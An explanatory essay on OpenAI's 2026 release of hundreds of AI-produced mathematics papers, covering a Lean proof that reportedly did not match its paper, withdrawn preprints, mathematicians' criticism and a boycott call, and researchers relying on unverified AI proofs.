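A reader can accept a Lean proof without trusting whoever wrote it, as long as they trust the checking software and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. The second condition can fail. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but the check doesn't cover the argument in the paper.

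Most of the October results had no such check. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, that leaves about 216 without one. If a hypothetical 5% of those were seriously wrong, there would be about 11 bad results, and readers wouldn't know which. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors in less than 24 hours.

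OpenAI's reputation got the unchecked papers a reading that an unknown author's papers might not have had. The mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

That reputation is also under strain. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the AI industry's rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of the subject. An association of mathematicians has asked colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. A boycott could leave even correct proofs unread. One result that drew attention was related to the Riemann hypothesis, and the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said a human would instantly earn a Fields Medal for it. A model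 can't hold the medal, but mathematicians could use its result as they would a human's.

Some mathematicians already build on AI's work. OpenAI lists five papers that followed from its model's May 2026 disproof of a conjecture about distances between points. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that one of the October proofs, of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, had removed technical difficulties from his research, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Nobody had yet verified that proof, and Kim didn't know whether anyone understood it. If it is wrong, he will have to find another way past those difficulties.
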